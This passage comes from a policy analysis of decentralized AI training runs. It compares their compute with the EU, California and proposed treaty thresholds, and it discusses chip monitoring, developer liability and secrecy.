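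As of early December 2026, no later run is known to have broken the record. Pluralis-8B used less compute, Orion-100B stopped after two days, and Teutonic-I's developers haven't published its total compute. A few runs are weak evidence for a trend, and one large project could change the apparent trend, as Consilience would have if Nous Research had completed it.

Growth may slow, because the projects of 2020 were tiny and later developers gained a lot from a one-time move to servers with the best data-center GPUs. Further growth has to come mainly from more participants, newer chips or longer runs. Epoch AI's reference cases imply that networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold and, with longer runs, use 50 to 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI says this would allow three to six more years of rapid growth, but at the current pace of 20-fold per year, compute would reach these limits in 1.3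 to 2.8 years.

Growth in frontier compute could also slow if companies rely more on better algorithms, as Anthropic's low compute figures for 2026 suggest. This would narrow the gap in compute, but not necessarily the gap in ability.

### What the developers did next

Prime Intellect's next large model, INTELLECT-3, is perhaps the best evidence of how appealing decentralized training is in practice. Released in November 2025, it has 106 billion parameters and started from an existing open model. Prime Intellect trained it on a cluster of 512 H200 GPUs in 64 interconnected servers, even though the work was fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the kind of training that is easiest to spread over the internet and that the company had already distributed for INTELLECT-2.

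Prime Intellect has the most experience of decentralized runs, but it trained INTELLECT-3 on a single cluster of 64 linked servers when it wanted a competitive model. This suggests that a developer who can afford such a cluster has little to gain from spreading the servers across sites, though it doesn't prove that a decentralized run would have failed. Epoch AI may be right that INTELLECT-3's success prepares the way for larger decentralized runs, since much of the software could be reused.

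The company's business has moved in the same direction. In October 2026, its website listed training, inference, compute and research. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026), published on that site, describes infrastructure for large groups of AI agents, automated research and reinforcement learning. According to Sacra, Prime Intellect earns its money by renting out GPUs, managing customers' training, running models and providing isolated environments for agents. It still brings together hardware from many providers, but as a marketplace where customers rent single GPUs or whole clusters.

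Pluralis Research has kept to the original aim, and most of the outside machines in its 2026 run had consumer GPUs. The Marin project has found another way to train a large model in public. Open Athena started the 535-billion-parameter run in September 2026 with GPUs donated by the foundation of Jen-Hsun Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Lori Huang. With 23 billion active parameters and a planned 18 trillion tokens, the run would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B. A single donor offered more compute than any decentralized network has yet put into one model.

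## What the runs mean for rules based on training compute

Several laws and proposals apply only to models trained with more than a certain number of FLOP. Such a threshold is less direct than a rule based on what a model can do, but developers can estimate compute before they start training. They can measure a model's abilities only afterward, when it may be too late to contain a dangerous one. That is why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, favors limits on compute.

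Large amounts of compute are also easy to notice when they are in one place. In the institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) consider data centers with 100,000 AI chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect difficulties below 100. A frontier run takes thousands of chips, so inspectors would have a short list of sites to watch. Epoch AI points out that many monitoring proposals therefore depend on internet training staying far behind the frontier.

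The laws in force in the EU and California place duties on whoever develops or releases a model, wherever the chips are, while the draft agreement would have inspectors monitor the chips. Decentralized training makes that monitoring much harder but changes less for laws that regulate developers.

### The thresholds

| Threshold (FLOP) | Rule | Status | What follows above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Draft agreement | Proposed | Inspectors must approve the run and may monitor it |
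| 10²³ | EU AI Act guidelines | In use, not binding | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 10²³ | Draft agreement | Proposed | Ban on further training of existing models |
| 10²⁴ | Draft agreement | Proposed | Ban on training |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | In force | Extra duties for models with "systemic risk" |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | In force | Transparency duties for frontier developers |

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This lower EU threshold is only a guide, since a narrow model above it may not qualify and a versatile one below it may. Providers of general-purpose models have to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, though free and open-source models are exempt from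 most of the documentation. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that don't comply.

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The threshold was unchanged as of July 27, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The same article requires the Commission to update the threshold when technology makes that necessary. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one.

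California's threshold counts the compute used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. New York's similar law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that it covers the same models. California's threshold may still change, because a state department must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

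No government has adopted the draft agreement, which Scher and colleagues describe as lacking the necessary political will.

### Where the runs fall

| Run | Compute (FLOP) | Under the draft agreement | Under the EU's guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 2.6 × 10²² | Needs approval | Below 10²³ |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | Needs approval | Below 10²³ |
| Consilience (evaluated checkpoint) | 2.9 × 10²³ | Needs approval | General-purpose |
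| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | Needs approval | General-purpose |
| Consilience (as planned) | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Banned | General-purpose |

None of the completed training came near the EU's upper threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP or California's threshold of 10²⁶. Covenant-72B would have needed 21 times as much compute to reach the first and about 200 times as much to reach the second. The smaller runs fall below the EU's lower threshold and the larger ones above it. Freshfields, a law firm, reports that the draft guidelines had set that threshold at 10²² FLOP, which all four runs would have exceeded.

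A decentralized developer may not know exactly how much compute it used. The EU's guidelines ask for estimates accurate to within 30%, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). Covenant AI had to infer its token count because participants could change their training code, but its estimate would have to be almost five times too high for the model to fall below 10²³ FLOP.

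Alibaba did most of the training for INTELLECT-2, so the run needs separate treatment. In the EU, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute. If the original took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third is about 1.2 × 10²⁴, at least 60 times what Prime Intellect's weight updates took. The EU also counts compute used to generate synthetic data, even data the developer discards. That probably covers the rollouts, but they could not plausibly bring the total to a third. Under the draft agreement, the run would probably have needed approval but stayed below or close to the 10²³ FLOP limit on further training.

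A fixed threshold is somewhat stricter for decentralized runs, because the compute they waste counts toward it. If splitting a run carries a compute penalty of 1.5, a decentralized model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP is only about as good as a centralized one trained with 6.7 × 10²⁴. Better algorithms make the threshold less strict, and their effect grows over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After two years at that rate, a run the size of Covenant-72B could produce a model that would take 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train today.

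Centralized developers benefit from the same progress. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so they would not individually meet California's definition of a frontier model. (A company is covered once it has started training a single model above that threshold, as the National Law Review explains.) Compute thresholds would have this weakness even if nobody trained over the internet.

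### Who is responsible for a decentralized run

Laws that regulate developers only work if someone can be held responsible. Under the EU's guidelines, the provider of a model built by a consortium is usually its coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the facts and contracts. For the five public runs, the providers would probably be Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Covenant AI and Pluralis Research, because each chose the model and the training data and published the results under its own name. Someone who lent a GPU for a week would be unlikely to count as the provider.

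Psyche uses a blockchain program as its coordinator, but that doesn't change this, because Nous Research still decided what to train. The difficulty would arise if a run had no coordinating organization.

The developers' business plans could also affect their legal duties. The EU's open-source exemption requires public weights and no monetization, so a larger model sold under Pluralis Research's plan, which divides the weights among participants, would not qualify.

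### Monitoring the chips themselves

The draft agreement would go much further by requiring governments to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor its use. Scher and colleagues chose this limit partly because 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴. That many H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own them.

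Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast links between them or are "networked to perform workloads together". Under the last criterion, the chips in each pretraining run would have counted as one cluster, however far apart they were. INTELLECT-1 used up to 112 H100s, and Pluralis-8B's GPUs had a combined peak speed equal to about 40 H100s. In Covenant-72B, even a single participant's eight B200s, which are about as fast as 18 H100s, would have exceeded the limit.

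The agreement would also require any run above 10²² FLOP to have written approval from American and Chinese inspectors physically present at the training facility. INTELLECT-1 used up to eight facilities and Pluralis-8B used hundreds of contributors' machines, so neither could realistically have met this condition. In practice, the agreement would rule out training over the internet above 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of the level at which it bans all training.

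MIRI's proposed thresholds would be difficult to enforce. MIRI itself writes that governments probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. A legal definition can treat scattered machines as one cluster, but inspectors would still have to find out that the machines were working together.

The agreement would therefore also restrict research, including work on decentralized training methods that would let people develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues argue that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if algorithms kept improving, and that monitoring them would be undesirable even if it were possible. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

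Such a restriction may achieve little because DiLoCo, DeMo and SparseLoCo are already public. It could slow further improvement but not withdraw the methods that made these runs possible. It would also affect ordinary work in data centers. Epoch AI reports that Google DeepMind and Meta study decentralized training partly to reuse older hardware and cope with failures.

### How much the runs change

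Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in *Import AI 409* that much AI policy assumes that only a few companies can gather enough compute to train powerful models. He suggested that if models like INTELLECT-2 proved good and made money, "loose federations" of organizations might pool their hardware to train powerful models too. He also predicted a run with 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025, and Covenant AI was training its 72-billion-parameter model by then.

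Clark's condition has not been met so far. INTELLECT-2 barely improved on the model it started from, and Prime Intellect trained its successor on a single cluster. But a federation of organizations is more plausible than one of volunteers. At INTELLECT-1's global utilization, 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would take about 33,000 H100s, or 33 organizations with 1,000 each, not counting any efficiency lost by splitting the work. A group of companies, universities and smaller governments could conceivably assemble that many. Such a group would broaden the range of developers, as Clark expects, but its members would be identifiable and bound by contracts, so laws like the EU's could still apply to them.

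Compute governance researchers Heim and Pilz told Transformer in 2025 that fears about decentralized training were overstated, because governments could track the chip purchases of the few companies with enough data-center capacity for frontier models. Cloud companies already record how much their customers use and could share that information. According to the article, connecting many small data centers would also require large, visible fiber projects.

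The point about fiber doesn't apply to the public runs, which used existing internet connections. The point about ownership has held up better, since none of these runs came near frontier scale. Transformer also cautions that reinforcement learning could change these conclusions because it needs fewer exchanges between chips. INTELLECT-2 partly supports this, but it was a small run and still needed a trusted central cluster.

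Epoch AI concludes more narrowly that a rule enforced only through large data centers can't control models small enough to train without them. The largest such run demonstrated so far, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and this limit will rise as networks grow. That is far below California's threshold but about half the level at which the draft agreement would ban training. The agreement's designers want a low threshold because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, but lowering it makes finding large data centers a less reliable way to enforce the ban. They acknowledge that higher thresholds are easier to monitor and say they gave this little weight.

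One reply to Epoch AI is that governments have other ways to intervene. Covenant-72B, Pluralis-8B and INTELLECT-2 each depended on services from particular companies, and a court order to those companies could have stopped the runs. Kryś and colleagues worry about a future network without such weak points, which could train or run a model that nobody could switch off. None of the public runs used such a network, so they don't show that one would work.

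### Proposed responses

Kryś and colleagues also worry that developers might split a run among several cloud providers to avoid oversight. They propose that providers verify their customers' identities, monitor workloads and share information, and that chipmakers build monitoring into the hardware. They think work on these measures is too slow. Identity checks would cover rented servers but not computers that people already own, such as many of those used in Pluralis-8B.

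They also want to keep export controls on chips, since training over the internet doesn't reduce the compute needed. The evidence on compute penalties strengthens this argument, because splitting a run usually increases the compute needed. They suggest controls could focus more on memory speed and on the links inside each server, which INTELLECT-1 relied on. Controls on links would matter less for a system like Pluralis Research's, where each worker is a single GPU.

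Kryś and colleagues don't conclude that governments should suppress decentralized training. They think intervention may be unnecessary if it stays well behind the frontier and defenses against misuse improve. They also think it could keep a few companies from controlling AI and let people contribute private data to training without handing it over. A rule that stopped all such runs would give up these benefits to prevent a risk that the existing models, roughly comparable to Llama 2 70B at best, have not yet been shown to pose.

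### The cost of dispersal and the cost of secrecy

Much of the policy debate is about developers who would want to hide what they were training from governments. The public runs provide little evidence about such developers, because the groups behind the runs announced them, recruited openly and published their methods. During INTELLECT-2, anyone could follow progress on a dashboard, where Clark counted 18 contributors across America, Australia and Northern Europe.

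These runs measure the extra compute and time it takes to train on scattered machines. For eight nodes under INTELLECT-1's global conditions, the estimated multiplier was about 1.8, not counting stoppages. That figure doesn't include what a developer would have to spend or give up to keep a run from being noticed, and no public run provides an estimate of that. Secrecy is separate from dispersal, since a government could train a model secretly in one building, while Prime Intellect trained one publicly on three continents.

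Openness also helped these projects succeed. Pluralis Research had more applicants than places, and Covenant AI attracted participants with public rewards. A secret project could not advertise for strangers, and each additional participant might report it. Scher and colleagues count on whistleblowers and interviews for this reason. Using fewer participants would reduce that risk, but each would have to supply more hardware, and larger sites are easier to find. This suggests that secrecy would make a large dispersed run harder, but it doesn't show how much harder.

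Developers wanted people to find the public runs, so the fact that these runs were easy to find is weak evidence that governments would notice a secret one. To test detection, inspectors would have to look for training runs they had not been told about.
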